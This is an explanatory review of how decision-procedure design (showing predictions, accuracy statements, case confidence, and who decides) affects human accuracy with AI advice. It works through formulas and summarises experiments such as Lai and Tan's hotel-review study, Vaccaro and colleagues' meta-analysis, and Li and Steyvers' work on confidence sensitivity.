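# How the design of a decision procedure changes human accuracy when machine predictions are added

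## What can go right and wrong when a person receives a machine prediction

In human–AI decision-making, a person uses a model's output when making a judgment. Radiologists read scans with a program's marks on the image, judges see a risk score before they set bail, and fact-checkers see a language model's verdict beside the claim they are checking. The accuracy of the final decisions depends partly on the model, but also on the decision architecture: what people see, in what order, who has authority over which cases, and when a case passes to someone else. Two offices with the same model and equally able staff can have different error rates because their procedures differ.

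This section uses the example of a fact-checker who reads short claims and decides whether each one is true. The screen also shows a prediction, which is the model's answer for that claim. The prediction may be a label ("false"), a probability ("82% likely to be false") or a flag that appears only beside suspect claims. The fact-checker considers the prediction and enters a final answer. In this procedure, which researchers call AI-as-advisor, the model recommends an answer and one person makes the final decision.

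A designer can change four things about the decision procedure. The first is what the screen shows. Besides the prediction, it can show an accuracy statement, which is a figure for how often the model is right over many cases ("87% accurate"), or the model's case confidence, which is its stated probability that its answer to this particular claim is right. The second is whether the prediction appears before or after the fact-checker records a judgment. The third is who decides. Under selective automation, the model decides some claims by itself and people decide the rest. The fourth is escalation, a rule that sends a claim to another person or to closer review when a stated condition is met. *Who Does What?* (Chappidi, Singh and Krauze, 2026) reviewed 113 papers on decisions supported by language models and distinguished 17 recurring roles for the model. It also tested different roles on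 real clinical cases and found that the choice of role affected the model's output, so the same model's output can differ between procedures.

### Reliance, discrimination and calibration

Suppose the fact-checker alone gets 65% of claims right, the model gets 80% right, and their mistakes are unrelated. Out of 1,000 claims, their answers then fall out like this:

| Fact-checker alone | Model | Claims | Possible effect of the advice |
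|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 520 | none, if agreement settles the matter |
| right | wrong | 130 | a right answer becomes wrong |
| wrong | right | 280 | a wrong answer becomes right |
| wrong | wrong | 70 | none, if agreement settles the matter |

Overreliance is following the model when it is wrong and the person alone would have been right, which can happen on 130 of the claims the fact-checker reviews. Underreliance is rejecting the model when it is right and the person alone would have been wrong, which can happen on 280. When the model and the unaided fact-checker are both wrong, following the model is still an error, but it isn't overreliance in this sense because the fact-checker would have been wrong anyway.

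When the machine disagrees with a person, let h be the share of its correct advice that the person adopts, and f the share of its wrong advice that the person adopts. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), for example, calls h "relative AI-reliance" and 1 − f "relative self-reliance".

Discrimination is a person's ability to tell the model's right answers from its wrong ones, measured by the gap between h and f. A fact-checker who accepts the model's answer in half of all disagreements, regardless of who is right, has no discrimination. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines reliance as appropriate only if people can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. By this definition, someone who accepts every answer from a highly accurate system may score well without relying on it appropriately.

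*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) separates discrimination from response bias, a general readiness to take advice, using signal detection theory, the study of how people pick out a signal from noise. Discrimination is d′ = z(h) − z(f) and response bias is c = −½[z(h) + z(f)], where z converts a rate into units of the standard normal distribution. A person with a positive c tends to reject contrary advice, whether it is good or bad.

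A model's probabilities are calibrated when they match frequencies, so that about 70% of the cases given a 70% probability turn out to be true. But calibrated probabilities may not help a person find the model's errors. If a model assigns 80% confidence to each of 1,000 answers and 800 are right, its confidence is perfectly calibrated, but it is the same for the 200 wrong answers as for the right ones.

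The usual goal is complementarity, in which a person and a model together are more accurate than the better of the two alone. For the fact-checker, that means accuracy above 80%. Beating the person alone, which researchers often call augmentation, requires only more than 65%. Where the law requires a human decision, any gain over the person is worth having because the model can't be used alone. Where the model could decide alone, a procedure that is 72% accurate takes up a person's time and is eight points less accurate than the model.

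Combining a person's prediction with a machine's does not guarantee more accurate decisions than either would make alone, even if both give calibrated probabilities. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) proved that any fixed rule for turning the calibrated probabilities of two or more parties into a yes-or-no decision will sometimes do worse than the least accurate party, unless the rule essentially always defers to the same party.

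### The accuracy of AI-as-advisor

Write p for the person's accuracy alone and q for the model's. Advice adds the cases in which the person was wrong, the model was right and the person switched. It takes away the cases in which the person was right, the model was wrong and the person switched:

accuracy = p + (1 − p)qh − p(1 − q)f

Berger and colleagues give an equivalent formula and realistic values for h and f. Across the ten datasets on which they compared using AI as an advisor with calling in a second person, people adopted right contrary advice 34% of the time (h = 0.34) and gave up their own right answer after wrong advice 20% of the time (f = 0.20). These averages are rough because only some of the datasets recorded individuals' answers both before and after they saw the advice. For the others, the researchers had to infer the rates by comparing a group that had advice with a group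 that had none.

With p = 0.65 and q = 0.80, the sum is 0.65 + 0.095 − 0.026, or about 0.72. The fact-checker is more accurate with the model than without it, but less accurate than the model alone. Out of 1,000 claims, the fact-checker corrects 95 mistakes by following the model, switches from a right answer to a wrong one 26 times, and keeps a wrong answer 185 times when the model was right. Underreliance is much the larger problem here, since a fact-checker who never adopted wrong advice, but changed nothing else, would still reach an accuracy of only 0.745.

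The pair beats the person when (1 − p)qh is greater than p(1 − q)f. For the fact-checker, h need only exceed 0.46 times f, so the pair can beat the person even without discrimination, when the person adopts the same share r of right and wrong contrary advice. The formula for the pair's accuracy then reduces to p + r(q − p), which lies between the person's accuracy and the model's. If the model is more accurate than the person, adopting some of its contrary advice therefore improves the person's accuracy on average. However, the pair cannot be more accurate than both the person and the model, so there is no complementarity without discrimination.

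The pair is more accurate than the model only if p(1 − q)(1 − f) is greater than (1 − p)q(1 − h). This means the person must keep a correct answer when the model is wrong more often than they keep a wrong answer when the model is correct. The fact-checker does the first 104 times and the second 185 times. If f stayed at 0.20, h would have to rise from 0.34 to above 0.63 for the pair to beat the model.

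The fact-checker adopts right contrary advice at a rate of h = 0.34 and wrong contrary advice at a rate of f = 0.20. In the signal detection model, these rates give a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about 0.63, so the fact-checker distinguishes right from wrong advice only weakly and has a marked tendency to reject advice. If the fact-checker became more willing to accept advice but d′ stayed fixed, accuracy could reach at most about 80.1%. Reaching that accuracy would mean adopting 98% of right contrary advice and 94% of wrong contrary advice, so the fact-checker would decide very little.

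Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, proved more general versions of both conditions and checked them on seven clinical datasets. In each, clinicians made a diagnosis, saw the answer of a real or simulated model, and then made a final decision. In three of the seven, clinicians with the model were more accurate than either the clinicians or the model alone. In the other four, the model was more accurate than the unaided clinicians, who wrongly overruled it more often than they rightly did. For instance, twelve radiologists reading knee scans were right 76% of the time alone and 77% with a simulated model that was itself right 80% of the time. They rightly overruled it 202 times and wrongly 238 times. In one of the three successes, endoscopists judging video clips of colorectal lesions scored 77% alone and 80% with an AI tool that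 scored 73% by itself.

The formula rests on some assumptions that real data do not fully meet. The most important is that the person's errors are independent of the model's. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgments on 3,957 items from tasks such as spotting deception or unsafe actions by AI systems. Committees of three raters were right on 62.5% of items and the language model Sonnet on 65.3%. If their errors had been independent, the committee would have been right and the model wrong on about 22% of items, but the actual share was 12.7%. Human and model errors were also correlated in the forecasting data in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026), and prompting the model to correct for human errors or to reason differently from people did not reliably remove the correlation.

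The pair has less to gain when the person and the model make more of the same errors. Shared errors remove equal numbers from the two groups of cases in which only one party is right, because the difference between those groups is always q − p. If 80 claims are removed from each group in the running case, only the fact-checker is right on 50 claims and only the model is right on 200. With h and f unchanged, the pair's accuracy falls to 70.8%, and it now needs an h above 0.80 to beat the model.

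A second assumption is that there are only two possible answers, so when the person and the model disagree, one of them must be right. With five possible diagnoses, both can be wrong, and a person who switches may swap one error for another. The formula also assumes that people never change their answer when the model agrees with them. But in the spinal X-ray data that Campagner and colleagues analysed, orthopaedists dropped an answer they shared with the model in 26 of 288 readings, and 16 of those changes were for the worse.

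A person's own accuracy, p, probably also changes when they see a prediction. On items that Sonnet got wrong, the committees in Shi and colleagues' study were right 36.7% of the time unaided, but only 20.6% of the time when raters saw up to three candidate answers from the model. The researchers did not treat this comparison as proof that seeing the answers caused the difference. But if seeing the model's answers makes people more likely to repeat its mistakes, accuracy measured without advice overstates what the person contributes to the combination.

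### What experiments find on average

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled the results of many experiments in a meta-analysis to see how often actual combinations exceed these benchmarks. They searched three databases for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To qualify, a paper had to report the performance of people alone, of the AI alone and of the two together, with enough detail to calculate an effect size. Of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified, and these described 106 experiments that yielded 370 effect sizes.

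The measure is Hedges' g, the difference between two average performances divided by their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. By convention 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. Combinations did better than people alone by 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74). Against the better of the two parties they did worse, by 0.23 (interval 0.07 to 0.39). The fact-checker at 72% is thus a fair picture of the average experiment. The averages for subgroups, from the supplement to Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), an earlier version of the same study, differ a good deal:

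| Experiments | Effect sizes | g against people alone | g against the better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 370 | 0.64 | −0.23 |
| Decision tasks | 336 | 0.65 | −0.27 |
| Creation tasks | 34 | 0.52 | 0.19 |
| AI more accurate alone | 249 | 0.74 | −0.54 |
| People more accurate alone | 121 | 0.40 | 0.46 |

In a decision task people choose among fixed options or give a number, while in a creation task they produce open-ended work such as a text. The gain for creation tasks could be due to chance, since its confidence interval runs from −0.09 to 0.48, but the difference between the two types is statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that creation tasks divide more naturally, with the person supplying the idea and the AI filling in routine parts. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between the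 results.

The last two rows show that adding a weaker model usually produced complementarity when people were the more accurate party, but adding people to a more accurate AI usually lowered its accuracy. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the model. They cite experiments by Cabrera, Perer and Hong, who used the same interface and models of the same 73% accuracy for different tasks. People scored 55% alone and 69% with the model on fake hotel reviews, and 81% alone and 90% with the model on pictures of birds.

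The formula gives this explanation some support. If errors were independent, a person who could not tell right advice from wrong would reach 69% accuracy on the hotel reviews by adopting, at random, 78% of the advice that contradicted their own answers. Adopting advice at random could not produce the bird result. Even people who never adopted wrong advice would have to accept about 65% of the correct advice that contradicted their answers to reach 90% accuracy.

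Some of the reversal needs no special skill at judging advice, though. If h stays at 0.34 and f at 0.20, as for the fact-checker, but the accuracies are those from the bird task, the pair scores 81.3%, slightly above the better party. With the same h and f, the fact-checker ended up eight points below the better party. People who mostly stick to their own answers end up close to their own accuracy, which works well if they are the better party. A reversal in the pooled data is therefore weak evidence about anyone's ability to judge advice.

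The meta-analysis is of limited use as a guide to design. It does show that most new procedures will look good if they are compared only with unaided people, even where the model alone would have done better. Results also varied widely around the average. Among decision tasks scored by accuracy, 140 of 315 effect sizes were positive even against the better of the person or the model alone. The figure of 0.64 against people alone may be somewhat too high, since statistical tests suggested that journals favour studies with large gains over unaided people.

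The evidence about particular features of a procedure is more limited. Experiments that showed explanations had an average effect size of −0.25 compared with the better of the person or the AI alone, and those without explanations averaged −0.21, a difference well within chance. But explanations were not randomly assigned to experiments, and the studies that used them also differed in their tasks, models and participants. Explanations could therefore help in one procedure and harm in another, with the effects cancelling out in the average. Other features hardly varied. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after input from the AI, and only four effect sizes came from experiments with a fixed division of subtasks between people and AI.

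The experiments also gave people little chance to learn when the model was wrong. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers and found that the typical study had a single session, 30 trials, no practice and no feedback on whether an answer was right. Only ten papers included conditions with feedback. In those conditions, the average effect relative to the better of the person or the model alone was 0.12, compared with −0.17 without feedback, and the gap was wider when people also saw explanations. No study had varied feedback experimentally, so this too is a comparison between studies that may differ in other ways.

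Another concern is that most of these experiments used models from before the spread of generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, have since pooled 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers on generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the papers and extract the data. The overall pattern is unchanged. People working with AI did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (−0.35, based on the 171 effect sizes that allow this comparison). The findings on design did change. Explanations, which had made no detectable difference in 2024, were associated with larger gains over people alone, and dividing the labour was associated with better results against both baselines. Vaccaro and colleagues call these analyses exploratory and say controlled experiments are needed to establish whether either feature causes the improvement.

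## Showing a prediction alone or with a statement of the model's accuracy

An experiment can isolate the effect of one element on the screen by giving randomly assigned groups the same cases and the same model, and changing only what appears beside the prediction. One of the smallest changes is adding a statement of the model's accuracy. This statement is the same for every claim, so it should mainly change how readily the fact-checker follows the model and do little to improve discrimination.

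### The hotel-review experiment

Lai and Tan (2019), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, tested the effect of stating the model's accuracy to people judging whether hotel reviews were genuine. They used 800 genuine TripAdvisor reviews of Chicago hotels and 800 fake ones written by paid writers for earlier research. A simple linear classifier, which scores a review by the words in it, learned from 80% of the reviews and got 87% of the other 320 right. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, then judged the same 320 reviews. Each worker practiced on three reviews with the answers provided, then judged 20 more without feedback, for 5 cents a review plus 2 cents for each right answer. Every condition had 80 workers, so each review received five judgments per condition.

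| What the screen showed beside the review | Workers' accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% |
| The prediction | 61.9% |
| The prediction and two similar reviews, one genuine and one fake | 69.7% |
| The prediction and a heatmap | 72.5% |
| The prediction and "87% accurate" | 74.6% |

The heatmap shaded the ten words that weighed most in the model's prediction, with darker shades for greater weight. Without the prediction, heatmaps and similar reviews raised accuracy only slightly above the 51.1% that workers managed alone, which is no better than guessing. Showing the prediction alone closed 30% of the gap in accuracy between unaided workers and the model, while showing it with a statement of the model's accuracy closed 65%.

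The statement could have helped by making workers follow the model more or by improving their discrimination. Lai and Tan measured how often workers' answers matched the prediction, which includes cases where a worker would have given the same answer anyway. With the prediction alone, workers agreed with roughly 65% of the right predictions and 60% of the wrong ones. With the statement, they agreed with roughly 81% and 70%. These rounded rates reproduce the reported accuracies to within 0.2 points:

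prediction alone: 0.87 × 0.65 + 0.13 × 0.40 = 0.618

with the statement: 0.87 × 0.81 + 0.13 × 0.30 = 0.744

Out of 1,000 reviews, workers who saw the statement got about 139 more right among the 870 that the model got right, and about 13 fewer right among the 130 that it got wrong. Their agreement with the model rose by about 15 points. If agreement had risen equally on right and wrong predictions, accuracy would have gone up by 11.3 points. Only the remaining 1.3 points of the gain came from workers better distinguishing right predictions from wrong ones.

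Even that small part may be due to chance. The gap between the two agreement rates widened from five points to eleven, but each condition had only about 208 judgments of wrong predictions, so the increase has a standard error of about five points. The gap was statistically significant only with the statement, but that alone does not show that the statement widened it.

The heatmap raised accuracy in much the same way. Workers who saw it agreed with 78.7% of all predictions and were right 72.5% of the time, which implies that they followed about 79% of right predictions and 74% of wrong ones. This gap of about five points is similar to the gap with the prediction alone. Lai and Tan preferred the heatmap to the accuracy statement because it gave similar accuracy without a strong claim about the model, and so seemed to leave people freer to decide for themselves. The implied rates weaken this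 argument, because workers with the heatmap accepted wrong predictions at least as often as workers with the statement.

In another condition, the heatmap shaded words at random. Workers then followed 73.4% of predictions, compared with about 64% when they saw the prediction alone. Random shading therefore raised reliance by more than half as much as the original heatmap did. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that explanations written by language models also raised reliance, largely on wrong predictions.

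### Whether people use the number

Lai and Tan also told some workers that the model was 70%, 60% or 50% accurate, although its predictions were the same as before and still 87% accurate. On a two-way choice, a model that is right half the time is no better than guessing, so workers who believed the 50% figure had no reason to use the predictions. Yet agreement with the model fell only a little as the stated figure fell. Workers shown the 50% figure still followed the model more than workers shown no figure. They were also more accurate, because the model was much more accurate than they had been told.

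Other workers saw the 60% or 50% figure followed by a count, such as "is correct 5 out of 10 times". Adding the count to the 50% statement lowered agreement by about 10% and accuracy by about 7%. With both the 50% figure and the count, neither agreement nor accuracy differed significantly from its level in the condition with no figure.

The workers may have mostly noticed that a number was present. A percentage suggests that someone has tested the model, and a worker may take this as a sign of quality without considering whether the result was good. The random heatmap fits this reading, because it also added a technical-looking detail with no useful content. But the number itself had some influence too, since agreement fell as the figure fell. The effect of the count suggests that part of the trouble was understanding the percentage. "5 out of 10" is easier to recognise as guessing than "50%",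 which can sound like a respectable score. Lai and Tan cite earlier research in which ordinary people, and even doctors, had difficulty interpreting and acting on percentages.

Workers who read "5 out of 10" still gave the prediction some weight. They agreed with it about 64% of the time, roughly as often as workers who saw no figure, whereas a worker who ignored the model would have agreed about half the time. This may not have been a mistake, since many of these workers were close to guessing, and a worker who is guessing does no worse by following a model that is right half the time. Repeating the test with people who are good at the task would be more revealing, because following such a model would make them less accurate. Lai and Tan did not try the count with the true figure, so their experiment does not show whether "87 out of 100" would work better or worse than "87%".

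Other evidence on how the stated accuracy affects people's reliance on advice is mixed. In *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021), three groups received the same advice, 80% of which was correct, with different descriptions of its accuracy. Statistical models of whether people responded to the advice, and how far they moved towards it, had largely the same coefficients in all three groups. But several earlier experiments reviewed in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that people rely more on systems described as more accurate.

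### What people expect before they see a figure

People's prior expectations may explain some of this disagreement. A stated accuracy gives someone a reason to rely on the model more if it is higher than they had assumed, and less if it is lower.

Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, tested this with transcripts of *To Tell the Truth*, an American television show from the 1950s in which three contestants claim to be the same person and only one is honest. Each of 545 participants read five transcripts and guessed who was honest in each. They then saw an AI's guess for each transcript and could keep their answer or switch. The researchers chose sets on which the AI had been right once, twice or three times out of five. About half of the participants saw the AI's score for their set, as both a count and a percentage.

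| AI's accuracy | Switched, no figure | Switched, figure shown | Change in accuracy, no figure | Change in accuracy, figure shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 14% | −5 points | +0.4 points |
| 40% | 24% | 17% | −2 points | +2 points |
| 60% | 25% | 23% | about +10 points | about +10 points |

The switching rates are shares of all transcripts, including those on which the participant and the AI already agreed. When participants weren't told the AI's accuracy, they switched about equally often whether the AI was good or bad. They expected it to be right on about 60% of transcripts. Separate groups, who were paid for accurate estimates and gave them before seeing the AI's guesses, expected the same. People who were told that the AI was 60% accurate therefore learned little new, and the statement had no significant effect. The lower figures were worse than people expected, and those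 who were told them switched less.

The transcripts differed between the three accuracy levels, so the effect of the statement has to be measured by comparing groups with and without it at the same level. With the worst AI, the statement prevented the significant loss of accuracy that people suffered without it. But participants who knew that this AI was right on only one transcript in five still switched to its answer on 14% of transcripts, even though random guessing would be right a third of the time.

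Expectations can explain why "87% accurate" raised reliance on the hotel-review classifier if the workers had expected lower accuracy. They cannot easily explain why "50% accurate" raised it too, because few people would expect a model to do worse than chance. Bhattacharya and colleagues' wording included a count, which may be one reason their low figures had the intended effect. But the experiments also differed in that the television task had three possible answers instead of two, and its participants committed to a guess before they saw the AI's.

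### Underreliance on a model known to be accurate

People often underrely on a model even when they are told, truthfully, that its accuracy is high. In the hotel-review experiment, workers who read that the model was 87% accurate rejected about 19% of its correct predictions. They scored 74.6%, but would have scored 87% if they had copied every prediction.

Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, found a similar shortfall among 373 people. Each participant read ten accounts of events such as an operation, a car accident or a missed deadline at work. Half of the accounts contained lies. A slider beside each account showed an AI's judgment, from −50 for a lie to +50 for the truth, with values near zero expressing doubt. Participants answered on the same scale. The AI was fictitious, and the researchers made its judgments right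 89% of the time for one group and 54% for the other. They told each group the figure. Because the stated accuracy changed with the actual accuracy and both groups were given a figure, the experiment cannot isolate the effect of the statement.

The results use the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen true account receives a higher rating than a randomly chosen false one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Participants with the more accurate model reached 0.76, while the model alone scored 0.90. Participants with the less accurate model reached 0.57, which was not significantly different from that model's own score of 0.54. Participants' ratings were closer to the predictions of the more accurate model, by about five points on a scale of 100. They took its accuracy into account, but far less than would have given them the best results.

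Participants resisted the AI's judgment more when it was an accusation. They moved on average 19 points towards the truth when the AI judged an account to be a lie, and 5 points towards a lie when it judged an account to be true. Loconte and colleagues suggest that people assume honesty by default and are wary of the social cost of a false accusation. They report that people deviated more from judgments with high case confidence, especially accusations. Some of that pattern comes from the scale, because a participant who always left the slider in the middle would be much further from a confident judgment than from a hesitant one. The researchers assigned confidence at random, so a confident judgment in this experiment was no more likely to be right than a hesitant one.

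Some participants may hardly have noticed the accuracy statement. After the task, 52 of the 493 people recruited failed to pick the model's accuracy out of six options. Loconte and colleagues excluded them from the main analysis, but an office couldn't exclude staff who overlooked an accuracy statement on their screens.

Another difficulty is that how much people should rely on the model depends on their own accuracy as well as the model's. Even participants who had read that the AI was 89% accurate rated their own performance slightly above the AI's on average, and people who thought they were better than the AI tended to deviate from it more. Bhattacharya and colleagues' participants were also overconfident. With the 60% AI, they put the chance that their own guesses were right at about 60%, which would make the AI no improvement, but only 37% of their guesses were right.

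In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants were told that an AI had been right about 76% of the time. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% before they saw its answer to 49.8% afterwards, about a third of the way to the AI's accuracy. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) studied fact-checkers online and attributed this kind of underreliance on AI more to people's overconfidence in their own judgment than to a low opinion of the AI. If overconfidence is the main cause, a statement of the model's accuracy corrects the less important of the two beliefs. Showing people their own past accuracy beside the model's would address both. Loconte and colleagues propose research on whether telling people about their limited ability to detect lies changes their trust in AI.

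Lai and Tan's workers were more modest. In the exit survey, about 40% underestimated how many reviews they had judged correctly, and only about 18% overestimated it. This may be one reason the statement affected them so much.

### Warnings of error and figures for types of case

An accuracy statement can also reduce overreliance. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), 175 students did an easy task, diagnosing a fictional disease from whether a tissue sample had more dark cells or more light ones. An AI labelled each of 60 samples. It was wrong on all ten samples with 40% dark and 60% light cells and right on the other 50. One group read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another that 80% were correct, and a third saw no figure.

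On the samples that the AI always got wrong, students made errors 13% of the time if they had read "20% wrong", 20% if they had read "80% correct", and 29% if they had seen no figure. Only the difference between "20% wrong" and no figure was statistically significant, and only in the second half of the samples. The three groups did about equally well on the other samples. Vicente and Matute recommend stressing the risk of error over the rate of success, although the two wordings did not differ significantly from each other. They also cite experiments by Kim and Song in which "80% accuracy" and a "20% error rate" both made people less willing to accept an AI's advice than no figure did, with no difference between the wordings.

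The accuracy statement may have worked by reminding students to look at the sample before accepting the AI's label, rather than by telling them how often the AI failed. Students given no figure estimated at the end that 22% of the AI's recommendations had been wrong, which was closer to the true 17% than the estimates of either informed group, yet they had still followed the AI. A second experiment, with 198 people, supports this explanation. A general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes, with no figure, reduced errors from about 30% to 17% on the samples that the AI always got wrong. In a third experiment, people who had both the AI and the warning still made more errors than people who worked without the AI.

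A single figure such as "80% correct" also doesn't show where the errors are. This AI was always right on five types of sample and always wrong on the sixth. From a statement that the AI is usually wrong on samples with slightly more light cells than dark, people would know when to overrule it. Because accuracy reported by type varies from case to case, it could help people tell correct predictions from wrong ones, as well as change their general willingness to follow the AI. Vicente and Matute did not test a statement of this kind. To provide one, a developer must know which types matter and have enough test cases of each. With 20 test cases of a type and a measured accuracy of 80%, the margin of error is about 18 percentage points in either direction.

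### When an accuracy statement should make decisions worse

The hotel-review experiment was a favourable setting for stating the model's accuracy. The workers were guessing and the model was far more accurate, so almost any increase in reliance on it would have raised their scores. When people are better at the task, relying more on the model can lower their accuracy.

Write p and q again for the accuracy of the person and the model, and h and f for the shares of right and wrong contrary advice that the person adopts. If a statement raises h by Δh and f by Δf, accuracy improves only when

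(1 − p)qΔh > p(1 − q)Δf

If the workers' unaided errors were unrelated to the model's, the agreement rates in the hotel-review experiment imply that h rose from about 0.28 to 0.61 and f from about 0.22 to 0.41. With p = 0.511 and q = 0.87, the statement of accuracy would have helped as long as Δh was more than 0.16 times Δf. By this estimate, Δh was about 1.7 times Δf.

Suppose the statement raised h and f by those same amounts for the fact-checker, who is right on 65% of claims alone and uses a model that is right on 80%. If h started at 0.34 and f at 0.20, accuracy would rise from about 72% to 79%. For a specialist who is right on 90% of claims alone and uses the same model, accuracy would fall from about 89% to 88%. To help the specialist, the statement would have to raise h by more than 2.25 times as much as f. A statement that raises h and f equally helps only if the model is more accurate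 than the person.

A model's stated accuracy can be very different from its accuracy on the cases at hand. Half of the reviews in the hotel experiment were fake. If only 5% of a website's reviews were fake, a classifier that still misjudged 13% of the genuine reviews and 13% of the fake ones would be 87% accurate overall, but only 26% of the reviews it labeled as fake would be fake. A moderator who assumed that each label was 87% accurate would accept these "fake" labels, even though tossing a coin would give better results on those reviews. Showing separate figures for the two labels, 26% for "fake" and 99% for "genuine", would avoid this mistake.

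An accuracy figure can also be out of date or come from a different kind of case. Lai and Tan point out that someone could copy a genuine review and post it as their own. A classifier that reads only the text could not catch this, however well it did on the test reviews. Figures that are too low also do harm. When workers saw the 87% model described as "50% accurate", along with the count, they lost most of the benefit that the true figure had brought. An old statement about a model that has since improved could have the same effect.

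The size of these effects among professionals is uncertain. Lai and Tan, Bhattacharya and colleagues, Loconte and colleagues, and Vicente and Matute all studied online participants or students, in sessions of 5 to 85 cases. A professional who has read thousands of scans or claims may have a better idea of their own accuracy. Someone who learns how cases turned out can also check the stated figure against experience, so they may not need the figure if it is right and may notice if it is wrong. *Anchor-In-The-Loop* (Suffel, 2026) describes an experiment on accuracy warnings over repeated decisions with a fallible system, but reports no results yet. Long use could also make overreliance worse if people stop examining cases closely. Workers who saw "87% accurate" finished the hotel-review task in 8.3 minutes on average, the shortest time in any of the nine main conditions, including the one with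 only the review to read.

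## Showing confidence and explanations for each case

Unlike an accuracy statement, case confidence can show the fact-checker which predictions to doubt, but only if it is usually higher when the model is right than when it is wrong. Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, call this property metacognitive sensitivity, or sensitivity for short. It is separate from calibration, as two models that are each right on 800 of 1,000 claims can show:

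| Model | Confidence shown | Claims | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 1,000 | 800 | 200 |
| B | 95% | 600 | 570 | 30 |
| B | 57.5% | 400 | 230 | 170 |

Both models are calibrated, but only B has any sensitivity. A fact-checker who is right on 65% of claims alone and always follows model A gets 800 claims right. With model B, the fact-checker can follow the model on the 600 confident claims and rely on personal judgment for the rest, which gives 570 + 260 = 830 correct. This assumes the fact-checker is still 65% accurate on the claims where the model is unsure. If those claims are hard for people too, the gain shrinks, and it disappears if the fact-checker's accuracy on them falls to 57.5%.

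The usual measure of sensitivity is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for model A and about 0.78 for model B. If model B showed 99% and 90% instead of 95% and 57.5%, its sensitivity would be the same, but its confidence would be badly calibrated. A fact-checker who believed the 90% would then follow the model on all 1,000 claims and lose the benefit. Developers can often correct calibration after training by converting the model's scores to new values. Raising sensitivity usually requires changes to the model's design or training, because a conversion that keeps the scores in the same order leaves sensitivity unchanged.

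### An experiment on sensitivity

Li and Steyvers tested the effect of sensitivity on 110 people recruited online. Participants watched three-second animations of coloured dots and judged which of four colours was the most common. They gave an answer and a confidence rating, saw an AI's answer and its confidence on a scale from 0 to 100, and could then revise their own. The correct answer appeared after each of the 100 trials. Each participant had one of five simulated AIs, with 21 to 23 people per AI.

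| AI's accuracy | AI's sensitivity | People before advice | People after advice | Best possible by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% | 66% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% | 71% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% | 75% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% | 82% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% | 78% |

The last column comes from Li and Steyvers' formula for a person who knows how often the AI is right at each level of confidence and follows it whenever that rate is higher than the person's own accuracy. With p for the person's accuracy, q for the AI's, and s for the gap between its average confidence on right and wrong answers (in log-odds, divided by their standard deviation), the result is

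accuracy = p[qΦ(r) + (1 − q)Φ(r + s)] + q[1 − Φ(r)]

where r = [logit(p) − logit(q)]/s − s/2, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. Φ(r) is the share of the AI's right answers that fall below the cut-off for following it, and Φ(r + s) is the share of its wrong answers that do. The first term therefore covers the cases that the person decides, and the second covers the right answers that the person accepts from the AI.

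Participants came within four points of these values. The formula treats a person as equally likely to be right on every trial, so someone who can tell when their own answer is unreliable could exceed these values. That may be how participants with the least sensitive AI slightly exceeded its accuracy.

People made significantly better decisions with the 55%-accurate AI than with the three 66%-accurate AIs that had lower sensitivity. An office that chose between these models by accuracy alone would pick the wrong one for this procedure. The advantage depends on people having useful judgment of their own. When they are close to guessing, they should nearly always follow the AI, so its accuracy matters much more than its sensitivity.

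The conditions favoured the use of confidence. With a sensitivity of 0.99, confidence almost completely separated right answers from wrong ones, and feedback on every trial let participants learn how often answers at a given confidence level were right. In real systems, the more accurate model will often also be the more sensitive one. Li and Steyvers found a correlation of 0.84 between accuracy and sensitivity across versions of open language models on a reading test.

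### Confidence from real classifiers

Displays of real classifiers' confidence have had smaller and less consistent effects. In *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance*, Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers (2023) asked 135 online workers to sort distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as bear and truck. Workers answered alone, saw a classifier's advice and answered again. Some saw only the classifier's top answer. Others saw all 16 categories in shades of green, with darker shades for higher confidence.

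The display raised the odds of a right final answer by 14% when the classifier was more accurate than people and lowered them by 23% when it was less accurate. It had no significant effect when the classifier was about as accurate as people. A worker who would otherwise be right 70% of the time would be right about 73% of the time with the more accurate classifier and about 64% with the less accurate one. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues suspect that poor calibration caused the harm, because the least accurate classifier's confidence was also the furthest from its accuracy. Their experiment can't separate the effect of calibration from that of accuracy, since the classifiers differed in both.

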